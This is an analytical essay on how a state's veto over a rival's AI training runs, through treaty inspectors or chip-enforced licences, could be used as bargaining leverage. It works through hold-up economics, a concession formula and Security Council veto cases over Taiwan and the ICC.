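# When a Rival's Veto over AI Training Becomes Leverage in Other Disputes

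## What a veto over another state's AI training would be

A veto over AI training would let one state stop another from training a large AI model. A treaty might grant this power, or engineers might build it into computer chips. Developers produce a model in a training run, a large computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips. Since 2024 several groups of researchers have proposed that states should be able to block each other's largest runs, so that no state races ahead and all of them can slow down if the technology becomes too dangerous. A state with that power could also use it as leverage in other disputes.

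Suppose that state A has built a data centre, secured the electricity and prepared the data for a training run, but its agreement with state B bars it from starting without B's signature. B raises no objection to the model but says it will sign once A cancels an arms sale to Taiwan. A can now give up the sale, wait, or break the agreement. A is the applicant, the state whose run needs approval, and B is the veto-holder.

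The case is hypothetical. Vetoes of this kind have been proposed, but no state is known to hold one over another state's AI training.

### Why anyone proposes one

The main fear is that a small lead in AI could keep growing, because a state whose AI systems speed up AI research gets better systems sooner and uses those to speed up the research again. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that states which fall behind might then find it practically impossible to catch up. The leader might even develop technology that undermines their deterrents, including nuclear ones. A state that sees this coming has a reason to act early and perhaps violently, and a veto would give it a less drastic option. Aarne and Petrie see the veto as leverage that a lagging state could use to press the leader to slow down or share its technology,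 and they do not expect states to exercise it regularly.

Other proposers mainly want a way to stop together. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear that AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task would escape human control and could wipe humanity out. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned of this outcome. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. For a joint halt, each government would need to be sure that the other had stopped, and neither would take the other's word for it.

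### How a chip checks a signed approval

Some versions of the veto require only a person with authority to refuse, while others depend on hardware that will not run without permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a small second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets, and designers could also make it destroy the chip.

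The check uses ordinary digital signatures. Each approving state holds a key, a secret number that lets it sign approvals. The manufacturer stores a matching public number in the guarantee processor when it assembles the device. To request approval for a run, A sends B a digital description of it. If B agrees, it signs the description with its key. The guarantee processor uses the public number to confirm that B's key produced the signature for this description, but the public number can't be used to create signatures. If the signature is valid, the run starts. The check fails if the signature was made for a different run or if A altered the description after B signed it.

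The same check works for permissions that expire. An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip stops or slows down, and the chip compares the expiry date with its own clock. The reason for this design, according to Petrie and colleagues, is that a chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block a command to stop, but cannot forge a renewal. B can therefore switch off A's chips by not renewing their licences.

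This hardware is not ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Scher and colleagues, adopting an earlier estimate, think that chip mechanisms strong enough for use between wary states need another two to five years of development. Their draft agreement therefore calls for gathering AI chips at declared sites and sending inspectors there.

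### The forms it could take

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined splitting control of a training run's "start switch" among several parties, who would cast digital "votes" and "vetoes". Chips would process a large workload only if every party had signed it. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock that requires several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. They called the proposal speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. The parties they named were regulators, auditors or an international body, so a rival state was not the obvious holder of the veto. But they recognised that a rule that keeps a lone actor from doing something reckless also gives enormous power to everyone who can refuse.

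Later proposals would give states this kind of veto. Petrie and colleagues mention chips that would need several states' approval for large new training runs. Aarne and Petrie suggest a veto over novel training runs at or beyond the scale of the strongest existing models, and over new, scaled-up deployments of existing models. They concede that this targeted version would be difficult to implement.

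The most fully drafted veto is in Scher and colleagues' agreement, and it does not depend on special chips. The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and bans any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, Article IV requires on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run in writing before training starts. Either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes. These terms are in the operative text of the draft, which is in an appendix. The summary in the body of the paper mentions only "coalition authorities" and omits that the United States and China each hold a veto.

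Several details of that text matter to anyone who might copy it:

- The veto covers middling runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already over the ban, so a refusal under Article IV would cost A a model well short of the 2025 frontier.
- The rule applies to every member of the agreement. A run in Japan would need the Chinese inspector's approval as much as a run in Texas would.
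- Inspectors must check that the training code uses only techniques on an approved list, but nothing in Article IV confines a refusal to that ground, and the inspectors face no deadline. The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment. There, a decision on a transfer has to rest on an assessment of the risk that the equipment is diverted or that the recipient leaves the agreement.
- A further veto sits above the inspectors. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. That body keeps the list of approved techniques. A member that blocks one addition to the list therefore blocks every monitored run that would have used the technique.

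In Aarne and Petrie's simplest veto, each bloc of states could disable much of the other's compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) by declining to renew its operating licences. This would be much blunter than an inspector's refusal, because it would affect not only training but also the chips that run existing models for hospitals, firms and ministries. Designers could limit the effect with a baseline ruleset, a restricted set of computations that a chip always permits even when its approvals have lapsed. Petrie and colleagues warn that a baseline would be technically very hard to get right, because nobody could reliably force owners to install later corrections to it.

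B could also hold a veto over the rules that the chips enforce. In one configuration that Aarne and Petrie describe, all the "approvers", a small group of major states or blocs, must sign every change to those rules. At first a refusal blocks only the change. But each version of the rules expires, after three months in their example, and the devices lock down if it has not been replaced by then. B's own devices would lock down too, because each signature applies to all the devices. Aarne and Petrie recognise that an approver could use the approaching lock-down to extract "excessive concessions". They think the danger would be greatest if the approver had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because the lock-down would then hurt only its rivals. Their main remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend the existing rules than to change them. They also consider keeping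 the full veto for chips used in AI research, on the view that everyone whom such research might endanger should consent to it.

| Form of veto | Proposed by | What a refusal stops | When it starts to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on each large workload | Sastry and colleagues | That run or deployment | At once, if the chips are waiting |
| Veto on novel, frontier-pushing runs | Aarne and Petrie | The new run; existing models keep working | At the next attempt to train a stronger model |
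| Written approval by US and Chinese inspectors | Scher and colleagues | One run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | At once, with no time limit |
| Licence for computations above a set size | Petrie and colleagues | All new large runs on the licensed chips | When the current licence expires |
| Operating licence for any use of the chip | Aarne and Petrie | Nearly everything the chips do | When the current licence expires |
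| Signature on changes to the chips' rules | Aarne and Petrie | First the change, later every device | When the current rules expire |

### Hold-up, linkage and refusals on safety grounds

Economists would call B's demand over Taiwan a hold-up, because B extracts better terms by using its power to block something that A has come to depend on. Before A joined the agreement and built its data centre, it could have rejected B's terms and lost little. Once A has spent the money and installed the chips, it loses something with every week of delay, and B can ask for a concession worth up to roughly that loss.

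Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on concessions in another. It is common in diplomacy and often harmless, since two governments that cannot settle either of two questions separately may be able to settle both together. Hold-up can occur without linkage, as when B refuses to sign until A pays a fee. A linked refusal combines the two, with B withholding its signature to win a concession in a dispute unrelated to the run.

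A refusal on safety grounds and a refusal used as leverage look the same from outside, because in both cases B does not sign. They differ in what would change B's answer. If B thinks the run is dangerous, a smaller run, better safeguards or more evidence should satisfy it. In the Taiwan case, B would accept the identical run as soon as A cancelled the sale.

B's use of the veto as leverage was easy to see because B stated its demand. A careful veto-holder would keep its demand to itself, and under Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft its inspector could ask for one modification after another, giving a technical reason each time. Sastry and colleagues point out that veto-holders need to know the relevant features of a run to judge it, and that some of those details are sensitive. A request for more information is therefore legitimate, but it is also a very good way to stall. B may also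 be sincerely worried about the model while wanting to stop the arms sale.

Some demands fall between the two kinds of refusal. If B refuses in order to make A slow its whole AI programme, it is using the veto as Aarne and Petrie want. The case is less clear if B holds out for a copy of the model, and they note that some people would welcome this sort of pressure as a way to force a fairer sharing of benefits. Even the arms sale is not entirely separate from AI, because Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips. B could argue that weapons for Taiwan bear on who controls the supply of compute, and Scher and colleagues admit that Taiwan's status complicates their agreement. A treaty that forbids "unrelated" demands would therefore need to define which demands are related.

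Linked refusals also threaten the agreement itself, and a small model in Aarne and Petrie's report can be extended to show how. Two blocs either keep an agreement, which is worth 1 to each, or race. Winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth nothing, and with probability d the race ends in a catastrophe that is worth nothing to anyone. The side that breaks the agreement first wins with probability p. Neither side gains by breaking it as long as

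W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, the agreement holds unless the first to leave has at least about a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would keep the chance below that, but they assume that cooperation preserves the existing balance of power and that nobody extracts anything. If B's linked refusals reduce the value of staying for A from 1 to 1 − c, the threshold drops to 67 per cent when c is 0.1 and to 50 per cent when c is about a third. At that point, A would do better to leave even if leaving first gave it no advantage. The figures are illustrative, and Aarne and Petrie warn that the result is sensitive to W.

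How quickly A could act on that calculation depends on the form of the veto. If the veto rests on inspectors, A can send them home and start training, though it risks sanctions or, under Scher and colleagues' draft, action to disrupt its AI work. If the veto is built into A's chips, A first has to find a way around the mechanism or manufacture chips without it, and B can keep refusing in the meantime.

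## Estimating how much leverage the veto gives

How much B can extract depends on how much A loses by waiting, how much B loses by refusing, and how long each can bear these losses. Economists worked out most of the reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s, while studying why some firms buy their suppliers instead of contracting with them. Part of their answer was that a party that invests before its terms are secure can lose much of the investment to the other party.

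### Why building first exposes the builder

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains this with a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher who promises $5,500 a day. The printer breaks even, because the press costs $1,500 a day to operate and $4,000 a day to buy, spread over its life. Once the press is installed, the printer cannot recover the full $4,000 from anyone else, because the next-best local customer would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can therefore claim a bad year, cut the payment to just above $3,500 and expect the printer to accept. The amount at risk is the $2,000 difference. Without a second customer it would be $3,000, because the printer's only alternative would be to move the press elsewhere.

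The same subtraction works for a data centre. If B blocks a frontier run, A can still use the chips to run existing models for paying customers. Suppose A values the chips at 15 units a month in the planned run and 5 in that next-best use. A then loses 10 units a month from B's refusal, however much it spent on the building. If B withholds an operating licence that covers every use of the chips, A loses the full 15.

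The printer has some power too, since a newspaper without a press misses tomorrow's edition. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who plan further ahead and can wait, generally did not. They also point out that a clear, enforceable contract doesn't remove the problem, because the threat of delay during a lawsuit can be enough to win concessions. An AI treaty that bans linked refusals would have the same weakness if A had to wait for a tribunal to rule.

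Williamson (2009), *Transaction Cost Economics*, describes how specialised investments turn a contest among many bidders into a relationship between a few, both during the contract and when it comes up for renewal. Only B can supply the signature that A's data centres need, so A is back in the same weak position whenever a licence expires or a new run is ready.

Williamson thinks most people do what they say most of the time, and that the trouble comes in exceptional cases where the stakes are high. B might sign every request for five years and then refuse during a crisis over Taiwan. A long record of prompt approvals would therefore be weak evidence of how B would act when the stakes are highest.

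B's veto can do damage even if B never refuses. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, model two firms that invest first and settle the details later. Bargaining is free and neither firm hides anything, so they always reach an efficient deal. They still invest badly, because each manager, when investing, gives half the weight to what would happen if the talks failed. Suppose preparing a training run costs A 40 and the finished model would bring in 50. If A expects to give B a concession worth 24 in exchange for its signature, it expects to lose 14 and does not build the model.

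The veto might deter A from building a data centre, which people who want AI to slow down may welcome, but A could also spend its money on escaping the veto. Klein and colleagues expect exposed firms to keep standby facilities they would not otherwise want and to choose less specialised equipment. A state might similarly stockpile unrestricted chips or pay for a factory to make them, and either would weaken the agreement.

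There is some evidence that governments behave this way. In *States Held Hostage* (2014), Carnegie calls it "political hold-up" when a state forgoes a productive investment because it would give another state more power to extract political concessions. She finds that World Trade Organization (WTO) membership increased trade most between politically dissimilar states and also raised fixed capital investment. Both findings fit her explanation that enforceable rules reduced the fear of extortion. In *WTO Membership as a Commitment Strategy* (2015), she adds that the targets are typically weaker states with dissimilar interests, which trade and invest inefficiently to protect themselves. Her work supports the mechanism but gives no figure for AI, where A may be the stronger state. She also argues, in *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* (2015), that institutions that solve the hold-up problem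 push coercion into other policy areas. If so, a ban on linked refusals might lead B to pressure A through tariffs instead.

### A formula for the concession

Suppose that a refusal would last T months and would cost A an amount a per month and B an amount b per month. Both sides know this, and after T months the run goes ahead with no concession. Call the concession p. (It is an amount here, not the probability of winning in Aarne and Petrie's stability model.)

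If the two sides don't settle, A loses aT and B loses bT. If they settle on the first day, A loses p and B gains p. Settling therefore leaves A better off by aT − p and B better off by p + bT. If they split the benefit of settling equally, then

aT − p = p + bT,

and solving for p gives

p = (a − b)T / 2.

The mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem gives the same result. It picks the p that makes the product (aT − p)(p + bT) as large as possible, which happens when the two factors are equal. Grossman and Hart assume the same equal split in their model, and expect their results to hold for many other divisions.

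The base case uses a = 10, b = 2 and T = 6. Without a deal, A loses 60 and B loses 12, so settling at once saves 72 in total. To split that saving equally, A concedes (10 − 2) × 6 / 2 = 24 to B, which leaves each side 36 better off.

The answer is easier to use in months. Dividing 24 by A's monthly cost of 10 gives 2.4, so B can expect a concession that A dislikes as much as 2.4 months of delay. In general, the figure is half of T, reduced by the fraction b/a. Someone drafting an agreement therefore needs to know only that ratio and the likely length of a refusal, not the price of a training run.

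| Change to the base case | a | b | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 24 |
| The refusal stops every use of A's chips | 15 | 2 | 39 |
| A blocks B's runs in return | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| B gains from A's delay | 10 | −2 | 36 |

The third row shows why it matters whether the veto is mutual. If A and B can block each other's runs equally easily and care equally about those runs, a equals b and neither can extract anything. This is unlikely between a leader and a laggard, because a state with few frontier runs of its own has little for the other side to block.

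Each assumption behind the formula could be wrong, and some of the errors would be large:

- **Patience.** The equal split assumes that neither side is in more of a hurry than its monthly costs imply. If B can hold out for two thirds of the benefit, the concession rises from 24 to 36, and if it gets only one third, the concession falls to 12.
- **Exit.** A will not pay more than it would cost to leave the agreement. If leaving would cost 15, the concession cannot exceed 15. This cap is low for a veto that rests on inspectors and much higher for one that A's own chips enforce.
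- **Knowledge.** B does not know a, and A has every reason to claim that it is in no hurry. One way for B to find out is to refuse and see what happens, so real refusals can last for months where the formula predicts a deal on the first day.
- **Reputation.** A state that pays once invites the next demand, which gives A a reason to hold out beyond what this run is worth. B has a reason for restraint, because other governments will be less willing to give it a veto over anything else.
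- **Common units.** An arms sale and a month of AI progress have no shared price. A's officials can still say how many months they would wait rather than cancel the sale. If they say four, the sale is worth 40 to them.

That last figure is hard to apply because A can't cancel six tenths of a sale. If A loses 40 by cancelling and B gains 40, an equal split would have B sign and also give back something worth 16, perhaps a tariff cut. If B refuses to give anything back, A must choose between losing 40 at once and losing 60 over six months. A would rationally cancel, and B would gain 40 instead of the 24 the formula gives.

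### What a month of delay costs

How much a country loses by waiting depends largely on how fast AI is advancing. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task models complete four times out of five was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). At that rate, the best models could handle tasks nearly three times as long at the end of a six-month refusal as at the start.

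Task length doesn't translate directly into money or military power, and A can continue its research during a delay, then train with better methods than it had at the start. Still, the loss could grow month by month if each model helps to build the next, as Aarne and Petrie fear. Suppose A's monthly loss starts at 10 and doubles every four months, as the task lengths do. Over six months A would lose about 105 instead of 60, and the concession would rise from 24 to about 47. This is a deliberately steep case, since nobody has shown that the loss from waiting grows as fast as the models' abilities.

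The events of 2026 suggest the opposite. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. By then Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which called for the industry to coordinate the speed of its progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed.

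So two of the leading laboratories found some delay bearable, and their heads said they wanted more of it. But the laboratories chose when to stop and could decide when to start again, and most of these pauses lasted weeks. Amodei was also asking for everyone to slow down together, and a delay that does little harm when shared can be ruinous if rivals keep training. If the American lead is as short as Scher and colleagues estimate, the six-month refusal in the base case could erase it. The first question in estimating a is therefore whether B's own laboratories, and those of states outside the agreement, would keep training during the refusal.

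The applicant is a state, and it may value the training run differently from the company that wants to carry it out. A company that has just had a safety incident might be privately relieved by a refusal that its government sees as an insult from a rival.

### When B's threat is believable

Suppose A refuses to cancel the arms sale. B can then sign anyway, or carry out its threat and lose 2 a month. If B wanted only the concession and is sure that A will never make it, B gains nothing by refusing to sign, and A may hold out, expecting B to sign. B's threat works only if A believes that B would carry it out.

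B might do so for several reasons. It may expect A to weaken first, which is plausible when A is losing five times as much each month. It may want other governments to see that its threats are real. If it made the demand in public, withdrawing it may be embarrassing. A secret demand is easier to drop, and a technical pretext makes refusing easier because it gives allies and neutral states less to object to. But secrecy is also risky for B, because it has to let A know what it wants, and whatever channel it uses can leave evidence.

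Rivalry makes the threat more believable and increases the concession B can get. If B gains from every month that A falls behind, b is negative, and B benefits from carrying out the threat. In a pure contest, in which B gains exactly what A loses, b is −10 in the base case and the formula gives 60. To avoid the delay, A would have to concede as much as it would lose from it. If B gains more from the delay than A loses, no concession that A is willing to make will get B's signature. A veto-holder that sincerely believes the model might kill its citizens could be in this position. It is not using the veto as leverage, and offering it a trade deal would not help.

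B would have some leverage without a veto. It could already restrict exports or raise tariffs, and Aarne and Petrie compare the veto to a milder form of a proposal in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The leverage the veto adds is what B could extract with it minus what B could have extracted by those means. If an export ban would already win B a concession worth 6, and B would use the veto instead of the ban, the veto adds 18 in the base case, not 24.

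"We will sign if you cancel the sale" could be a threat or an offer, depending on what A could expect if it said no. If the agreement entitles A to approval for any run that meets listed conditions, B is threatening to withhold something it owes. But if B may refuse for any reason, it can say that it owes A nothing and is offering its approval in exchange for the cancellation. Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft leaves open which of these applies, so A could sincerely call the statement a threat while B sincerely calls it an offer.

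### When linkage helps both sides

Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett made the economic case for ordinary linkage in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). Governments often reject a deal that would benefit the two countries combined, because one country would get all the benefit and the other can't easily be paid in cash. A second deal that favors the other country can replace the payment.

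Suppose that A would gain 5 and B would lose 2 from one agreement, while A would lose 3 and B would gain 6 from another. B would reject the first on its own and A would reject the second, but if they sign both, A gains 2 and B gains 4. James Sebenius showed in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding issues can create room for a deal in this way, but can also destroy a deal that was within reach. If negotiators tie a simple question to one on which neither side can move, both questions stay unsettled.

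Later tests broadly support the optimistic half of this. Christina Davis's *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) examined American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade, and found that combining agriculture with other sectors made it easier to open protected farm markets. Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) compared successful and failed alliance negotiations in Europe up to 1945, and found that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of an alliance. In both settings, linkage made a deal more attractive but either government could have declined it, so neither study provides much evidence about a state that can stop another from using what it has already built.

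A veto changes which bargains go through. Suppose that A would lose 20 by cancelling the arms sale and B would gain 30. They could make that bargain without a veto if B offered something worth 25 in return. Now suppose that B would gain only 5. No voluntary deal is possible, because B would offer at most 5 in return. With the veto, A would still rather lose 20 than lose 60 by waiting, so it cancels the sale and B gains 5. Ordinary linkage has to leave both sides better off than they were before the talks, whereas a deal made under a linked refusal only has to leave A better off than the refusal would.

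### Where bargaining about AI turns into hold-up

The arms sale is an easy case, but a state that uses its signature to demand something about AI is harder to judge, because Aarne and Petrie count such demands among the purposes of a veto. They also want laggards to have this leverage soon. A state that lets its rival proceed in return for a promise not to build certain weapons may later be so far behind in technology and wealth that it has little left to bargain with.

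A useful way to separate most foreign-policy demands from demands about AI is to ask whether B would want the same concession if A had no training run for it to approve. B would still want the arms sale cancelled. But it would have no need to ask A to slow down if A were not training anything, and it could not ask for a copy of a model that A was not going to make. This test won't settle every case, and Taiwan is the hardest because of its chip factories.

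The theory of hold-up distinguishes between demands made before and after A commits its money. If the agreement sets out a duty to share models before A builds, that duty is a condition of joining, and A can still decline. The same demand is hold-up if it is made when the data centre is finished and A is paying for electricity, even though it concerns AI and even if sharing would be fair.

| | Before A has invested | After A has invested |
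|---|---|---|
| **Demand about AI** | Negotiating the terms of the agreement | Hold-up, though Aarne and Petrie welcome some of it |
| **Demand about another dispute** | Ordinary linkage | Linked refusal |

The top right-hand cell is the contested one. The parties usually can't write down every condition in advance, though requiring it would be simpler, and Grossman and Hart show that the distortion in investment disappears when they can. When a contract between a publisher and a printer does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. The holder of a veto likewise decides the cases that nobody foresaw. With AI, those cases are a large part of the reason for having a veto. If a new training method proved dangerous in a way that no treaty had listed, B would need to be able to say no, and perhaps to insist on terms that nobody had discussed when A started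 building.

A workable rule might let B reopen the terms only when the danger from a training run has changed, and ask only for what would reduce that danger. B could then demand a slowdown if it could point to the new risk. A demand for a free copy of the model would be harder to justify under this rule, since a second copy does not make a dangerous model safer, although it may make B less afraid of being left behind. Aarne and Petrie note that a state sharing its models might reasonably charge a market price for access. If the agreement fixed that price before A built anything, B would have much less to gain from holding out for better terms.

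## How Security Council vetoes have been used over unrelated disputes

Since 1945, the United Nations Security Council has given a few states a veto over matters that other states care about, and some of them have used it much as B does in the Taiwan example. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. The UN Charter does not require states to give reasons for a veto, and neither does Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft.

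Peacekeeping is the closest parallel. The Council usually authorises a mission for some months at a time, and the troops go home unless it passes a new resolution before the mandate ends. A single permanent member's veto can therefore end a mission, just as B could switch off A's chips by not renewing their licences. Since 1991 permanent members have vetoed three missions over unrelated disputes. The UN force in Macedonia had to leave, while the Council approved the missions in Guatemala and Bosnia within two weeks, after the vetoing member had reached a deal. A fourth mission, in Haiti, avoided a veto because its sponsors agreed to shrink it.

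Three of these four cases were about Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. In the 1990s Taipei offered aid to states that would recognise it, and Beijing wanted to stop them from recognising it.

### Guatemala, 1997

On 10 January 1997 China vetoed the dispatch of 155 military observers to Guatemala, where the government and left-wing guerrillas had signed a peace agreement twelve days earlier. The mission was small, at $3.4 million for three months, but the two sides had agreed that their ceasefire would take effect only when the UN's observers were in place. Because they had made the ceasefire depend on an approval they did not yet have, they were exposed to pressure from any country that could veto it.

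China openly tied its veto of UN military observers for Guatemala to Taiwan. According to the UN's meeting summary, *Security Council Fails to Authorize Deployment of UN Military Observers* (1997), the Chinese ambassador, Qin Huasun, complained that Guatemala had backed Taiwan's cause at the UN for four years and had invited Taiwanese representatives to the signing of the peace agreement. He said that China might reconsider if Guatemala took "concrete actions" to correct these mistakes. The other fourteen members voted for the mission. Guatemala's delegate had asked the Council to keep bilateral matters out of its deliberations, and Costa Rica's said that the veto would harm the UN more than Central America.

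Ten days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1094, which authorised the same 155 observers for the same three months. Qin told the meeting that China and Guatemala had found a solution after many rounds of talks (United Nations, 1997). Qin's *Letter dated 20 January 1997 from the Permanent Representative of China* (1997) confirms that they had reached an agreement but gives no terms. The letter is mostly about Taiwan, but the preamble to the resolution on the Guatemalan ceasefire refers to it.

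The best account of what China required of Guatemala comes from unnamed UN sources quoted by Haq (1997) in *The China Veto and the Guatemalan Peace Process*. They said that Guatemala did not have to apologise or break its ties with Taipei, but had to stop raising Taiwan's status in the General Assembly, where all UN members sit. Tubilewicz (2004), in *Taiwan's "Macedonian Project," 1999–2001*, also calls this a reported promise. If the sources were right, China settled for a change in Guatemala's conduct at the UN when it might have asked for a good deal more.

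Guatemala had to wait ten days and, apparently, make that promise. The veto also hurt China's reputation. The *Washington Post* called it "particularly cynical", and one of Haq's sources said that some countries were now talking of bringing up Taiwan at the next General Assembly, which was what China wanted to prevent.

### Macedonia, 1999 to 2001

Macedonia, now North Macedonia, had about 1,050 UN troops on its borders to stop the wars in the rest of Yugoslavia from spreading. They were the UN's first preventive force, and their mandate was due to expire on 28 February 1999. On 27 January a new Macedonian government recognised Taiwan in the hope of large investments.

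China made its demand explicitly, but outside the Council. Tubilewicz reports that on 31 January the Chinese ambassador in Skopje warned that China would break off relations and reconsider its support for the UN force unless Macedonia reversed its decision at once. The government confirmed the decision on 8 February. Its ministers thought that a major power would not punish a small, poor state like this, or that American pressure would prevent it. On 25 February China vetoed a six-month extension of the force's mandate. The vote was 13 to 1 in favour, with Russia abstaining.

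Qin gave different reasons for the vote this time. According to the United Nations (1999) summary of the meeting, he said that the situation had stabilised, that the force had met its original goals and that the UN should spend its scarce money in Africa and other troubled regions. He did not mention Taiwan. When others accused China of acting for bilateral reasons, he called this unfounded and said that every state had a sovereign right to decide on the merits.

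Parts of this explanation were true. The force cost about $4.1 million a month, and by the United Nations' accounts member states owed it $20.3 million in contributions. But Qin cited the Secretary-General's latest report as proof that the force had done its job, and in that report the Secretary-General recommended keeping it for another six months because fighting in neighbouring Kosovo could spill over. Canada's delegate said the facts did not support China's argument, but the Council had no power to override the veto.

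Russia abstained at the same meeting because it wanted the force to concentrate on monitoring an arms embargo, and it had proposed amendments to that effect. A change to the mission would have changed Russia's position, but changing China's would have required a new Macedonian policy on Taiwan.

At first the veto won nothing, and Macedonia kept its ties with Taiwan. Its prime minister seemed pleased with the veto, because he expected NATO troops to replace the UN force (UNPREDEP) and wanted to be closer to the alliance. NATO already had soldiers in the country, as the headline of a dispatch from Skopje by AIM noted: *UNPREDEP Is Leaving, But NATO Is Here!* (1999).

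Macedonia switched recognition back to Beijing on 18 June 2001, almost 28 months after the veto. It undertook to have no official relations with Taiwan "in whatever form", according to a communiqué published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2001). By then an ethnic Albanian rebel army was fighting the government, and Macedonia thought it might need the Council's support for a new peacekeeping force. The Taipei Times (2001) reported Taiwan's explanation that Macedonia wanted the backing of a permanent member in its civil war.

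That makes the veto look like a delayed success, but Tubilewicz thinks money also played a large part. The Macedonian government had expected over $1 billion from Taiwan. By mid-2000 its foreign ministry counted $6.4 million in direct financial assistance and no direct investment, although Taiwan claimed to have provided far more. The party that had arranged the deal had also left the government. Tubilewicz blames Taiwan's mismanagement as much as Chinese pressure or the fighting. The Chinese pressure that moved Macedonia seems to have been the prospect of another veto at a time when it would do more harm, and the 1999 veto made that prospect easy to believe.

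Macedonia lost its UN force, and NATO's members took on part of the burden. No one can show that a thousand soldiers with orders to watch and report would have prevented the 2001 conflict.

### Haiti, 1996

In February 1996 the Secretary-General recommended keeping 1,900 troops in Haiti for six more months to protect a newly elected government while it trained a police force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Mission in Haiti Is Extended for Four Months* reported that China held up the decision for days, and that diplomats attributed the delay to China's anger at Haiti and the United States over their overtures to Taiwan. Hours before the mandate expired, the Council approved 1,200 troops for four months, the most that China would accept.

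Canada then sent another 600 to 700 soldiers at its own expense, which brought the total back to roughly the number the Secretary-General had wanted. According to the United Nations (1996) summary of the meeting, its delegate called the arrangement far from ideal and no model for future missions. China's threat therefore affected who paid for the soldiers more than how many there were. Haiti does not appear to have given anything up over Taiwan, and it still had diplomatic ties with Taipei when Haq wrote a year later.

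The mission kept shrinking. In June the Secretary-General asked for 1,200 troops, but the draft before the Council provided for 600. In December the number fell to 500, and the Council set July 1997 as the latest possible end date. Haq attributes that end date to the threat of a Chinese veto, and Tubilewicz says China twice threatened to veto the Haitian mission. The dispute over Taiwan probably doesn't explain all of the cuts. The UN was short of money, and the Secretary-General had himself proposed a smaller force partly for that reason. A veto-holder with a hidden motive could ask for the same cuts as one worried about the budget.

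### Bosnia, 2002

In the fourth case, the United States vetoed the extension of the UN's police-training mission in Bosnia on 30 June 2002. It wanted immunity from the International Criminal Court for its soldiers and officials on peacekeeping duty, and had no complaint about the mission itself. The court, which tries war crimes and which the United States had not joined, was to gain its powers the next day. The United States also threatened to block other missions as they came up for renewal.

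The Council extended the Bosnian mission a few days at a time, then gave way on 12 July. Resolution 1422 asked the court for a twelve-month exemption for peacekeepers from states that had not joined it, and the Council declared its intention to renew this request every year. The Council also extended the Bosnian mission that day. Bosnia itself lost very little, but the governments that had joined the court, including France and the United Kingdom, had to vote for an exemption from rules they had just helped to establish.

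The demand was only loosely linked to Bosnia, but it was connected to peacekeeping, because the Americans worried about what might happen to people they sent on such missions. It falls somewhere between the demands about AI and the demands about Taiwan that the previous section distinguished.

The United States renewed its exemption in June 2003, with three members abstaining. In June 2004, weeks after photographs appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, it could not find the nine votes it needed and withdrew its draft. Its veto could not help it pass a resolution of its own. Because the exemption lasted only a year at a time, the states that had granted it could refuse to renew it. Guatemala's reported promise could also be reversed, whereas an arms sale that A cancels may be hard to revive once the buyer has gone elsewhere.

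### Why the threats won such different amounts

Macedonia thought it had what political scientists call an "outside option", the power to act elsewhere if the Council blocks a resolution. Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) considers a superpower that wants the Council to approve an intervention that other permanent members dislike. If the only alternative to a resolution is to leave things as they are, one determined opponent can block it forever. If the superpower can credibly go ahead alone or with allies, its opponents may accept a resolution they dislike in return for some influence over what happens, because the alternative is worse for them. The outside option therefore weakens the veto even when the superpower doesn't use it.

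NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo in March 1999, a month after China's veto on Macedonia and without the Council's authorisation.

The same reasoning, which is the exit cap from the bargaining formula in another form, gives a rough account of the four cases.

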